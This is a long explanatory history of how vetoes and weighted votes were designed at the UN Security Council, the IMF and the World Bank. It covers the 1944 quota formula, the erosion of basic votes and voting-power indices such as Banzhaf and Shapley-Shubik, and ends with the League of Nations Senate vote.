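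According to the U.S. State Department's minutes for 6 June, Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, told the other great powers that the provision on the tenth session meant nothing in practice but might make the difference in the vote. Gromyko opposed it because he thought the public would see the Charter as temporary. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator in the American delegation, supported it, arguing that states that expected a review would save up their amendments instead of proposing a flood of them in the first years. The provision went into Article 109, but any change that a review conference recommended would still need ratification by all five permanent members, and the UN has never held such a conference.

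At the same meeting, Gromyko asked for a right to leave the organisation. The Charter contains no exit clause, but the committee recorded an understanding that a member could withdraw in exceptional circumstances, for example if it could not accept an amendment that changed its rights. This gave states without a veto weaker protection than a formal exit clause would have.

### Ratification by the US Senate

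The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. Truman said in his closing speech that nobody claimed it was a final or perfect instrument and that changing conditions would require readjustments. The Charter still needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which had refused to approve the League's Covenant a generation earlier.

Roosevelt had prepared for the Senate vote by putting prominent Republicans, including Vandenberg, in the delegation. President Woodrow Wilson had taken less influential ones to Paris in 1919. The veto helped even more, because it assured senators that the Council could not order American troops into action over American objections. Vandenberg was "thrilled" to find it "so conservative from a nationalist standpoint". Truman later wrote that all his civilian and military experts had favoured the veto, and that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement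 without it. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., a Republican senator, said that his grandfather, who had led the fight against the League, would have approved of this treaty. On 28 July the Senate consented to ratification by 89 votes to 2.

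## How did money become votes at the IMF and the World Bank?

Eleven months before governments signed the UN Charter, the delegates at Bretton Woods agreed to favour the strongest states in a different way, by tying votes to members' financial contributions. This gave the United States about 28 percent of the votes in the Fund. American officials had first decided how they wanted the largest members to rank, and then asked an economist for a formula that would produce that ranking. This economic formula supposedly determined how much each member contributed.

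### The four jobs of a quota

The founders expressed quotas in dollars, and the IMF now uses Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit worth about $1.42 in April 2016.

Suppose a member has a quota of 100 million SDRs. It must pay that amount when it joins, up to a quarter of it in SDRs or other members' currencies and the rest in its own. It gets 1,000 votes, one for every 100,000 SDRs, on top of its basic votes. Under the limits in the IMF's *Quota Reform* (2016), it could normally borrow up to 145 million SDRs in a year and 435 million in total under certain types of loan. SDRs are a reserve asset as well as a unit of account, and members can exchange them for one another's currencies. The IMF occasionally creates more and distributes them in proportion to quotas. If it distributes SDRs equal to 10 percent of all quotas, this member receives 10 million.

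The negotiators of 1944 dealt only with contributions, votes and loans, because the IMF did not create SDRs until about 25 years later. Even so, using a single number for all three was awkward. A poor country that depends on one crop may need to borrow heavily when the crop's price falls, but it has little to contribute. Delegates at Bretton Woods often complained about this. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised the formula, later thought that the Fund could easily have used three numbers: one based on trade to set loans, one based on reserves to set contributions, and one based on economic and political importance to set votes.

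Tying votes to contributions made some countries less eager for votes. South Africa and Venezuela held a lot of gold and dollars and preferred small quotas because members had to pay part of the quota in gold.

### A formula made to fit

Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury's chief international economist, drafted the American plan for the Fund in 1942. In his first version, a country could change its exchange rate only with three-quarters of the votes. The United States expected to have more than a quarter, so it could have stopped any other country from devaluing its currency. Other governments would not accept this rule and White eventually dropped it, but the proposal gave them a good reason to care about their own share of the votes.

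One of White's early tables gave the United States 61 percent of all quotas, which was probably more than he wanted. He had in mind an American quota of $2.5 billion to $3 billion, about as much as the Treasury already held in a fund created by the 1934 devaluation of the dollar. The Treasury could contribute that money without asking Congress for more.

In mid-April 1943 White called Mikesell to his office. Buira, in *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, quotes Mikesell's recollection of the instructions. The quota formula had to use gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade, but Mikesell could choose the weights. It had to give the United States a quota of about $2.9 billion and the United Kingdom, with its colonies, about half of that. The Soviet Union's quota should be just under the United Kingdom's, and China's somewhat lower. White wanted the main military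 allies to have the largest quotas, in an order that Roosevelt and his secretary of state had approved.

Mikesell took four days. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had official figures for national income, so he estimated it for the other countries from wage rates, household spending and tax data. He admitted to taking some freedom with the estimates, and went through dozens of combinations before he arrived at this:

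Quota = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X*/*Y*)

*Y* is national income, *R* is gold and dollar holdings, *M* is average annual imports, *V* is the largest variation in exports, and *X* is average annual exports. A later IMF staff paper, *Quotas and Voice* (2005), explains the reason for each term. Income and reserves indicated how much a country could contribute, while imports and unstable exports indicated how much it might need to borrow. The multiplier at the end raised the quotas of countries whose exports were large compared with their income.

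For a country with a national income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and an export variation of $300 million, the four terms in the first bracket are $200 million, $50 million, $100 million and $30 million. They add up to $380 million. Exports are a tenth of income, so the multiplier is 1.1 and the quota is $418 million. Nearly half of the $380 million comes from something other than income, so changing the weights can move a country up or down a lot.

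Mikesell's coefficients agree with the IMF's own history of the formula where the two can be compared. The staff paper records that the IMF halved the original coefficients in 1962–63, to 0.01 for income, 0.025 for reserves and 0.05 for payments abroad, which had replaced imports. These are exactly half of Mikesell's. The coefficient for export variability was 0.2276, not half of Mikesell's 0.10, presumably because the IMF had also changed how it measured variability.

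Even with so much freedom, Mikesell could not reproduce White's ranking. The formula worked for the United States and the United Kingdom, but it gave the Soviet Union little more than half the British figure and France roughly twice the Chinese figure. To put France below China, he would have had to assume that France's national income was less than half of Britain's, but the available information put it at two-thirds or more. The first list that circulated inside the Treasury, in June 1943, left France out, and by January 1944 officials had simply changed the numbers.

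| Quota, millions of dollars | Mikesell's formula | Treasury list, January 1944 | Final schedule, July 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 763 | 900 | 1,200 |
| China | 350 | 600 | 550 |
| France | 700–800 | 500 | 450 |
| India | just over 350, with Burma | 300 | 400 |

Much of this story rests on what Mikesell remembered fifty years later, but the final schedule supports his account. It gave the United States $2,750 million, the United Kingdom $1,300 million, the Soviet Union $1,200 million and China $550 million, the ranking White had asked for in April 1943.

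### The quarrels over quotas

American, British and Canadian officials had agreed on most of the Fund's design before the conference opened. The hardest remaining issue was quotas. They determined how much a country could borrow, and governments also saw them as a measure of national prestige.

Fred Vinson, an American official who later became chief justice, chaired a fifteen-country committee on quotas. He handed out a list of them and called it a basis for discussion. More than half of the delegates objected strongly to their own quotas, and several demanded to know where the figures came from. White had told Mikesell not to reveal the formula, so Mikesell gave what he called a "rambling twenty-minute seminar" on the factors involved (also quoted in Woodward 2007, *IMF Voting Reform*). He tried to make the process sound scientific, but thought the delegates could tell it was mostly political.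 After a long silence, Louis Rasminsky of Canada, who had already promised the Americans his support, moved to accept the list.

The Soviet Union did best at the conference, where its quota rose from $900 million to $1,200 million, just behind the United Kingdom's. China lost $50 million from the January figure but kept fourth place.

France also lost $50 million and fell further behind. Pierre Mendès France, who led its delegation and later became prime minister, asked why France ranked below China and had only a third of the British quota. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, explained that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. Mendès France was furious. He represented de Gaulle's government, with which Roosevelt was on bad terms, and Mikesell believed that Mendès France took the figure as a deliberate insult. France had much less bargaining power than it would have at San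 Francisco a year later.

India's quota went up by $100 million, but India was still dissatisfied. It recorded a formal reservation, as did Australia, France and Iran. Egypt, Greece, New Zealand, Yugoslavia and China withdrew theirs before the end.

The IMF later judged that at least two of the complaints had merit. It raised France's quota in 1946 and Iran's in 1948, in both cases because the initial quota was low, according to a 2005 staff paper. India does not appear among the countries that received such a correction.

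### 250 votes for every member

Some governments also objected to tying votes so closely to quotas, as the Soviet Union did when delegates met in Atlantic City in June 1944 to prepare for the conference. The British wanted votes on the Fund's executive committee to reflect each country's importance, but not necessarily to follow quotas very closely. The resulting formula gave every member 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every $100,000 of its quota. Woodward describes this as a "rather unequal" compromise between countries that wanted one vote per member and those that wanted votes based purely on economic size.

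The United States therefore had 27,750 votes: 250 for being a member and 27,500 for its quota. Panama and Liberia had the smallest quotas in the schedule, at $500,000 each. That was worth only five votes, but the basic votes brought each country to 255. The shares below are based on the IMF's count of 99,390 votes for the 45 countries in the 1944 schedule.

| | Quota, millions of dollars | Votes | Share of quotas | Share of votes |
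|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 13,250 | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| India | 400 | 4,250 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Panama | 0.5 | 255 | 0.006% | 0.26% |

The American quota was 5,500 times the size of Panama's, but the United States had only 109 times as many votes. Without the Soviet Union, which never joined, the American share of the votes rises to about 32 percent.

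Basic votes favoured small economies, whether rich or poor. A member gained from them only if its quota was below the average of about $196 million. India and China were poor, but each had a smaller share of the votes than of the quotas. Luxembourg, with a quota of $10 million, clearly gained.

### How the basic votes shrank

The treaty fixed basic votes as a number and not as a percentage. At first this worked in favour of small members. They made up 11.3 percent of all votes under the 1944 schedule, and 15.6 percent by 1958, because the Fund had grown to 68 members and each newcomer brought 250 votes. (Buira starts from 12.4 percent, which is what the schedule gives without the Soviet Union and Denmark.)

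Then quotas began to grow much faster than the membership. Buira gives the example of a country with a quota of 10 million SDRs. It has 100 votes for its quota and 250 basic votes, so basic votes make up more than 70 percent of its total. If all quotas rise tenfold, it has 1,000 votes for its quota but still 250 basic votes, which are now 20 percent of its total. Its share of the Fund's votes has fallen, even though its quota has grown as fast as everyone else's. This affected many countries, because 28 of the original members had quotas of $50 million or less.

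By the end of the century, total quotas were 37 times their original size. Basic votes had fallen to 10.3 percent of all votes by 1976, 5.6 percent by 1983 and 2.1 percent by 1998. The small members' share shrank whenever the Fund raised more money through quotas, without any government having to propose a cut, and reversing this required an amendment to the treaty.

In 2008 the members agreed on such an amendment. It set basic votes at 5.502 percent of all votes, so they now rise automatically when quotas do. According to figures the IMF published in 2013, Tuvalu, the smallest member, had a quota of 1.8 million SDRs and 755 votes. Its quota accounted for 18 of those votes. The other 737 were basic votes, almost three times the old number.

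The reform stopped the decline in basic votes but only returned them to roughly their 1983 share, which was half their share in 1944 and about a third of their peak in 1958.

### Today's formula and today's votes

From the early 1960s the IMF used four more formulas alongside Mikesell's. They contained the same kinds of variables but gave more weight to trade and its fluctuations, which helped small countries that exported raw materials. A member's calculated quota was the higher of the original formula's result and the average of the two lowest results from the other four.

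A single formula replaced all five in 2008. It takes a country's share of the world total on four measures and averages them with these weights:

- 50 percent for GDP
- 30 percent for openness, or how much the country trades and pays across its borders
- 15 percent for the variability of its foreign receipts and capital flows
- 5 percent for its official reserves

The GDP figure in the IMF's quota formula is a blend, with 60 percent of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent on GDP at purchasing-power exchange rates, which allow for lower prices in poorer countries. China and India look larger on the second measure, so the blend was both a statistical choice and a compromise over how high they would rank.

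The IMF then raises each country's weighted average share to the power of 0.95, a "compression factor" that narrows the gap between large and small members. A 20 percent share becomes about 21.7 percent and a 0.1 percent share becomes about 0.14 percent, so the larger share goes from 200 times the smaller to about 153 times. Finally, the IMF scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

The formula still does not set anyone's quota. The staff paper of 2005 notes that the treaty doesn't mention formulas and that the Executive Board had never formally adopted one. Governments use the results as a starting point for bargaining, and some of the bargains are easy to spot. After a review in 1990, Germany and Japan had identical quotas, although Buira puts Japan's economy at twice the size of Germany's. In 2001, China's quota became exactly equal to Canada's. The United Kingdom and France still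 have identical quotas.

Rich countries sometimes get smaller quotas than the formula would give them. In 2005 the advanced economies had 61.6 percent of quotas, while the old formulas would have given them 67.6 percent. Asia's developing economies, including South Korea and Singapore, also had much less than their calculated share, and Africa had more than twice its own. The United States had 17.4 percent, close to its calculated share of 17.2 percent.

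In a copy of the IMF's table of voting power, the United States has 831,401 votes, or 16.5 percent. *Voting power* (2020) reproduces the table as it stood in November 2020 and shows Japan just ahead of China. India's share in that table follows from its quota of 13,114 million SDRs and the 1,465 basic votes that every member had in 2020. Sierra Leone, a low-income country, had 0.07 percent in a list that the IMF compiled before the last large increase in quotas took effect in 2016. That increase came with a commitment to protect the poorest members' shares.

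| | Share of votes, 1944 schedule | Recent share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.9% | 16.5% |
| Japan | not a member | 6.15% |
| China | 5.8% | 6.09% |
| India | 4.3% | 2.63% |
| Sierra Leone | not a member | 0.07% |

China has almost the same share as in 1944, when Roosevelt's promise secured it a higher rank than its economy justified. Its economy is now the second largest in the world. India's share has fallen, partly because the India of 1944 included what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh. According to an IMF statement (2026), the 2008 formula was still in use in April 2026, though members had agreed to work on a new one.

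### Shares in the World Bank

The World Bank copied the Fund's voting rule, giving each member 250 votes plus one for each share of $100,000. Gianaris (1990) points out in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* that only members of the Fund can join the Bank, while a country can belong to the Fund alone. White also wanted the two institutions to have the same distribution of contributions, but this proved difficult because a share in the Bank gave a country much less than a contribution to the Fund did.

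A larger quota let a country borrow more from the Fund. A larger subscription to the Bank's capital brought more votes and larger liabilities, but no right to borrow any particular amount. The Bank would raise most of its money by borrowing from investors, and the capital was mainly meant to reassure them. The Bank could lend $20 million of a $100 million subscription. The other $80 million stayed with the member unless the Bank needed it to pay its debts.

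Countries that had fought for large quotas in the Fund therefore asked for small subscriptions to the Bank. The Soviet delegation wanted $1,200 million in the Fund but refused to go above $900 million in the Bank, and the Latin American countries also thought they should pay less. Canada and China offered to take on more. To close the remaining gap, Morgenthau allowed White to raise the American subscription from $2,750 million to $3,175 million. At the closing session, Morgenthau announced that Moscow had just accepted $1,200 million after all. The United States kept its larger subscription, so other governments' reluctance to pay brought it 4,250 extra votes, as many as India had in the whole Fund.

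The founders let each member stop the Bank from lending the currency that member had paid in, a veto that the Fund's rules did not contain in this form. A Mexican delegate criticised this at length, partly because a government might use it just to keep its capital at home. The veto caused little trouble in practice, since the Bank lends mostly borrowed money. The United States could have withheld its own dollars from a loan, but it has never been able to veto the loan itself.

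The Bank now has its own formula for shareholdings, based on the size of a country's economy and its contributions to the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries. Votes can differ from the formula by as much as they do at the Fund. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, a Reuters report from October 2026, puts the American share at around 16 percent. China has around 6 percent, less than half of what the formula suggests.

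### Directors and constituencies

Ministers and central bank governors from every member sit on the Fund's Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year. They have handed most decisions to the Executive Board, which meets several times a week. It began work in 1946 with twelve directors. The five members with the largest quotas each appointed one, and the other countries formed groups called constituencies to elect the remaining seven. An Egyptian proposal to give regions such as the Middle East their own directors failed, according to the Cato Institute's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered*.

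The board grew as colonies became independent and joined. African members gained two seats in 1963 and 1964, and a 1972 understanding guaranteed that they would keep two, a modest version of what Egypt had asked for. The board now has 25 directors for 191 members. Since 2016 all directors have been elected, though each of the largest countries elects its own.

Suppose one country in a constituency has 60 votes and ten others have 4 each. The director casts all 100 together, so if a majority of those votes decides how, the largest country controls all of them. Canada has been in roughly this position with the Caribbean countries in its constituency. Woodward cites an analysis by Dennis Leech and Robert Leech, who found that 41 members would have no influence on the board even if every constituency decided by a vote of its members.

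When no country has a majority in a constituency, more depends on which members can agree to vote together. In 2007 one of the two African constituencies had 19 members. South Africa held 29 percent of its votes, Nigeria 27 percent and the other 17 countries 44 percent. South Africa and Nigeria could together outvote the rest, but either could also join with enough of the smaller members to outvote the other. The 19 countries together had 3 percent of the Fund's votes, and the 24 countries in the other African constituency had 1.4 percent.

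Gianaris writes that the founders meant directors to answer to the countries they represent. The Fund's chief lawyer, whom Woodward quotes, took the view that a director is an official of the Fund and does not have to vote as those countries instruct. In practice, a director appointed by a single government followed its instructions, because it could remove him. Countries that had jointly elected a director could not dismiss him before his term ended.

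Large constituencies also tend to pass the director's post from one country to another every two years. This gives more countries a turn, but Buira notes that a new director often needs a year to learn how the Fund works. If a director asks for changes that the permanent staff dislike, they can wait for the next director.

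## How much power do these rules give?

The United States has about 16.5 percent of the IMF's votes, but a member's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51. A can pass a proposal with either B or C, but B and C together have only 50 votes. B therefore has no more power than C, even though it has 49 times as many votes.

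Changing the threshold for a decision can change every member's power, even if each keeps the same number of votes. If decisions need 99 votes, A and B must agree, and C's vote never affects the outcome. If they need all 100, each member has a veto, so C is as powerful as A.

*Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) mentions a real member in C's worst position. Before 1973, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a proposal usually needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members had cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

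### Two ways to count

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote would decide the outcome. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published one in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, and applied it to the US Congress among other bodies. They assumed that members declare support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

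Three members can line up in six orders. With a threshold of 51, B is pivotal only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. A is pivotal in the other four, so A has 66.7 percent of the power and B and C have 16.7 percent each. In general, the index of member *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

Here *n* is the number of members. The sum runs over every group of other members that would lose without *i* and win with it. The size of the group is *s*. The group can arrive before *i* in *s*! orders, and everyone else can arrive afterwards in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders.

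John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, ignored the order in 1965 and looked only at which combinations of members win. A member is critical to a winning combination if the combination would lose without it. In the example, the winning combinations are A and B, A and C, and all three together. A is critical to every one of them, B only to the pair it forms with A, and C only to its own pair with A. That makes five critical positions, of which A has three (60 percent) and B and C have one each (20 percent). The formula is

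β(*i*) = η(*i*) / Σ η(*j*)

where η(*i*) is the number of winning combinations to which *i* is critical, and the sum covers all members. Dividing η(*i*) by 2 to the power *n* − 1 instead gives the probability that *i*'s vote settles the matter when every other member tosses a coin.

The two indices also define power differently. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Banzhaf's index treats power as influence over the decision, while Shapley and Shubik's treats it as the share of a prize that a member can expect when the winners divide it up.

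### The Security Council

The usual calculation leaves out abstentions, so a decision needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members to reach the required nine.

An elected member can therefore be pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones. Those three can be any of the other nine, which gives 84 possible groups. Each group of eight can arrive in 8! orders, and the six members who come after the pivotal one can arrive in 6! orders. Out of 15! orders in all, the elected member's share is

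84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.00186, or about 0.19 percent

The ten elected members together have about 1.9 percent of the voting power. The permanent members divide the rest equally, so each has 19.6 percent, about 105 times as much as an elected member.

Under the Banzhaf index, an elected member is critical when all the permanent members and exactly three other elected members vote yes, which happens in 84 ways. A permanent member is critical when the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes. The ten elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, and fewer than four vote yes in 176 of these, so a permanent member is critical in the remaining 848. The total number of critical positions is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, which gives a permanent member 16.7 percent of the power, about ten times an elected member's 1.7 percent.

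The gap is even smaller by a third index, Deegan–Packel, which makes a permanent member only 2.5 times as powerful as an elected one, as Abe (2026) points out in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*. This index counts only winning combinations that would fail if any member left, which on the Council means five permanent members and exactly four elected ones, and gives all nine equal credit. A permanent member belongs to every such combination and an elected member to 40 percent of them. Abe observes that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to quote the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters have an incentive to quote one that makes power look spread out.

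The choice of index can even change whether a reform appears to have helped elected members. When the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, an elected member's Banzhaf index rose from 1.59 to 1.65 percent, and *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concludes that elected members gained power. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* concludes that they lost power, because each elected member's share on the Shapley–Shubik index fell from 0.22 to 0.19 percent. The permanent members are stronger on all three indices, but how much stronger depends largely on the index used.

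### What the veto does to its holders

Power indices that add up to 100 percent can't show how often a body reaches a decision. Abe notes that power is equally dispersed among nine members whether they need unanimity or a simple majority, although they will pass far fewer proposals under unanimity.

Fifteen members voting yes or no can produce 32,768 patterns of votes. With the five vetoes, 848 of these patterns, or 2.6 percent, pass a proposal. If any nine yes votes were enough, 9,949 patterns, or 30.4 percent, would pass it. Almost all of the difference comes from requiring the permanent members to agree. Once all five have voted yes, 83 percent of the elected members' possible voting patterns are enough to pass the proposal.

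The sociologist James Coleman separated two kinds of power that the indices above combine. A member's power to prevent is the share of passing voting patterns that it could defeat by switching its vote to no. Its power to initiate is the share of failing patterns that it could make pass by switching to yes. The table shows both powers for the Council and for an imaginary rule under which only one state has a veto.

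| | No vetoes | One state has a veto | Five states have vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that pass | 30.4% | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| Veto-holder's power to prevent | 30.2% (every member) | 100% | 100% |
| Veto-holder's power to initiate | 13.2% (every member) | 24.6% | 2.7% |

If only one state had a veto, it would gain both power to prevent decisions and power to initiate them. When five states have vetoes, each is still sure of blocking a decision but is much less able to get one passed than if no state had a veto. An elected member has less of both powers, with a 9.9 percent power to prevent and a 0.3 percent power to initiate. The arrangement makes sense for a government that fears hostile decisions more than it wants the Council's help, which is a fair description of the Soviet Union in 1945.

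### Thresholds at the IMF

The Council's rule can also be written as a weighted vote. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that this works if each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and passing requires 39 of the 45 votes. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have only 38. A permanent member then has 15.6 percent of the votes, and the threshold is 86.7 percent. The United States is in a similar position when the IMF amends its treaty, with 16.5 percent of the votes and a threshold of 85 percent, but it is the only IMF member that can block an amendment alone.

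Most decisions of the IMF's Board of Governors need only a simple majority. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) asks which threshold would bring members' power closest to their share of the votes. She calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent and compared it with their vote shares in several ways. One measure added up the gaps between power and votes. Small members' gaps hardly affect that total, so another used the member whose power was most out of proportion to its votes. The best match came at 58 or 59 percent, depending on the measure.

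| | Share of votes | Share of power, 50% threshold | Share of power, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% |
| Kenya | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.22% |

With a simple majority, the United States has a much larger share of the power than of the votes, and the other countries in the table have a slightly smaller one. With a 58 percent majority, the American share of power is 16.93 percent, close to its share of the votes. The simple-majority result fits an older estimate by Dennis Leech and Robert Leech, cited by Woodward, that the United States had 20.4 percent of the power in the Board of Governors when it had 17.1 percent of the votes.

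Raising the threshold to 58 percent would make decisions harder to reach. If every member voted at random with its current votes, about half of all proposals would pass at 50 percent and only about a quarter at 58 percent. It is also unclear why power should match the votes so exactly, since the votes are based on quotas that governments bargained over. Petróczy takes the existing distribution of votes as the intended one, so her result is much less useful to someone who thinks India has too few votes.

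In the 85 percent column, the United States has no more power than Germany, even though it has a veto. The Banzhaf index produces this result because the threshold is so high. When members vote at random, fewer than one combination in 10,000 reaches 85 percent, and those that do usually only just reach it. Losing any large member would then defeat the proposal, so Germany is critical nearly as often as the United States. Small members are also critical more often, and their share of the total rises.

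But IMF members don't vote at random. They usually negotiate until nearly everyone agrees, and then the large members are far from equal in their power to block an amendment. An amendment supported by every country except China has 93.9 percent of the votes and passes, while one supported by every country except the United States has 83.5 percent and fails. So although 2.90 percent is the correct answer to Banzhaf's question, it doesn't mean that Germany and the United States are equally able to stop an amendment.

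A high threshold can also work against the United States. When the Americans proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions, John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation at Bretton Woods, pointed out that it would protect them from unwelcome decisions but also let groups of smaller countries block their proposals. Current voting shares support his point. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14.1 percent of the votes, just short of the share needed to block a decision that requires 85 percent, and Indonesia's votes would take them to 15.1 percent. But a blocking group has to include some fairly large economies, since all the countries of sub-Saharan Africa and all other low-income countries together had only 8.3 percent in 2007, according to Woodward.

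Leech used Coleman's measures on the IMF's votes in 1999 and sided with Keynes, recommending that the Fund decide everything by simple majority. He argued that the United States should support this if it wanted more influence. With today's votes and everyone else voting at random, the American vote would decide about three-quarters of simple-majority decisions. If decisions required 85 percent of the votes, the United States could block any proposal but would almost never get its own passed. Whether it should accept Leech's advice depends on what it wants from the Fund. A government that mainly wants to protect its position would be giving up a guaranteed veto for a better chance of winning votes, and the IMF seldom holds votes.

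### How far to trust the indices

All these figures depend on ignoring members' alliances, rivalries and opinions. That is defensible when designing a constitution, since nobody knows who will be allied with whom in fifty years, but it makes the figures a poor forecast of what a particular body will do. The 2.6 percent for the Security Council, for example, rests on the assumption that every pattern of votes is equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index instead fits the assumption that every number of yes votes from zero to fifteen is equally likely. On that assumption, 16.5 percent of proposals would pass with the vetoes and 43.8 percent without them. The veto makes decisions much rarer under either assumption, but how much rarer depends heavily on which one is used.

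Alliances and feuds can matter more than the rules. If the United States, the United Kingdom and France always voted together and everyone else tossed a coin, the Council would pass 10.4 percent of proposals. If the United States and Russia never voted the same way, it would pass none. A feud between elected members has less effect. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) considers a case in which two elected members refuse to vote for the same proposal. The Banzhaf index of each falls from 1.65 to 1.50 percent, while the index of each other elected member rises to 2.06 percent and that of each permanent member falls from 16.7 to 16.1 percent.

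*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) notes that nine members are enough for a simple majority in the IMF's Board of Governors. With the current distribution of votes, they would have to be the nine largest members, which include the United States, China and Russia. The Banzhaf index gives this combination the same weight as any other.

The rich countries' habit of coordinating has the opposite effect. Woodward found that the eleven directors from developing countries had 30.4 percent of the votes on the Executive Board in 2007. Even if all eleven agreed, they needed support from at least five of the six other directors from outside the G7 (a group of seven rich countries) to reach a simple majority.

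Assuming that members vote at random also exaggerates the power of one large member among many small ones. In Petróczy's example, one voter has 20 percent of the votes, small voters share the other 80 percent equally, and the threshold is 50 percent. The large voter has 47.7 percent of the power by the Banzhaf index when there are 50 small voters, and 97.7 percent when there are 200. The small voters' random votes cancel out, so the large voter nearly always decides. By the Shapley–Shubik index it has about 25 percent of the power in both cases. Petróczy nevertheless prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing research by Leech in which the Shapley–Shubik index tended to understate the largest member's actual influence. However, the votes of small states with common interests don't cancel out, so the American 23 percent may be too high.

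Abstentions, which *The Security Council* describes as less consequential than negative votes, also complicate the Council's figures. In principle, nine elected members could adopt a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. The yes-or-no calculation omits this possibility, so it understates what elected members can do when the permanent members are indifferent or embarrassed.

### Influence without votes

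The indices also leave out everything that happens before a vote. If a permanent member signals that it will veto a draft, the sponsors may withdraw it. A rich state can offer an elected member aid in return for support. Whoever writes the first draft or sets the agenda can keep unwelcome options from being considered. Buira, quoted by Woodward, says that the IMF's special majorities have discouraged members from even discussing some difficult issues.

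McIntyre, a scholar of international organisations whom Zamora quotes, had a name for this kind of influence in 1954. She called it "invisible weighting", and thought that under any voting rule it would give the states with the greatest interest in a matter more influence than their votes provided. She also saw why such states might avoid using the votes they had. If an agency relies on governments to carry out its decisions, outvoting them achieves little. If it can act by itself, the dominant states will call a vote only as a last resort, to protect a vital interest. (Leech borrowed the phrase for something narrower, the amount by which a large member's voting power index exceeds its share of the votes.)

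Leech, like Zamora, thinks the formal rules still shape the bargaining. He compares the IMF to a company whose large shareholders rarely vote at the annual meeting but still have the managers' attention. The comparison is persuasive for a member with a veto or a big bloc of votes. It explains less well why one member with about a sixth of the votes so often prevails on matters that a simple majority could decide.

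The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that formal rules govern an international organisation in ordinary times, while informal procedures let the leading state take control when the stakes are high for it. A PONARS Eurasia account of a talk he gave on the book, also titled *Controlling Institutions*, reports his view that the United States "runs the show" at the IMF with 17 percent of the vote. In Stone's account, the other members tolerate the leading state's interventions as long as the ordinary rules serve them well enough, and the leading state has a reason to intervene sparingly, because members that can never rely on the rules have little reason to stay.

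Informal control is hard to measure because a state that gets its way quietly leaves few records. The same outcome might occur because other members agree with the United States, or because officials expect it to use its formal veto on a later question. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of informal control in the size and terms of IMF loans. If Stone is right, a leading state can give up some of its votes without losing much influence, and weaker members that win those votes may gain less than the indices suggest.

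## Did the privileges bring the powerful in and keep them in?

The strongest states presented vetoes and extra votes as a condition of joining. The bargain appears to have worked, as the permanent members have all belonged to the UN since 1945 and the United States has never left the IMF or the World Bank. That record could mean that these states would have stayed out without their privileges, that the privileges were enough to bring them in, or that the privileges later stopped them from leaving. The Soviet Union's insistence on a veto at the UN supports the first claim, but its refusal of the third-largest share of the votes at the IMF counts against the second.

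### The League of Nations and the US Senate

President Woodrow Wilson's plan for the League of Nations gave the United States a permanent seat on a small Council. Nearly all decisions of the Council and the larger Assembly needed the agreement of every member present, so each member had a veto. James quotes the League's historian F. P. Walters, who thought the drafters chose this rule partly to forestall opposition in the American Senate.

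The senators objected mainly to a duty that the veto did not cover. Under Article X of the League's Covenant, members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence against attack, and the Council would advise them how to do so. If Hungary had invaded Romania, the United States could have blocked the Council's advice, but by joining the League it would already have promised to preserve Romania's borders. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican senator who led the opposition, warned that Article X would take away Congress's power to declare war.

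A softer obligation might have satisfied enough senators. In November 1919, James writes, 35 of the 49 Republicans indicated that they would support the Covenant if it included a statement that Congress could require the country to withdraw. Lodge also wanted a statement that the United States would do nothing under Article X unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson refused such changes and urged his supporters to vote against a treaty that contained them. In the final vote, in March 1920, the treaty with Lodge's reservations won 49 votes to 35, seven short of the required two-thirds.

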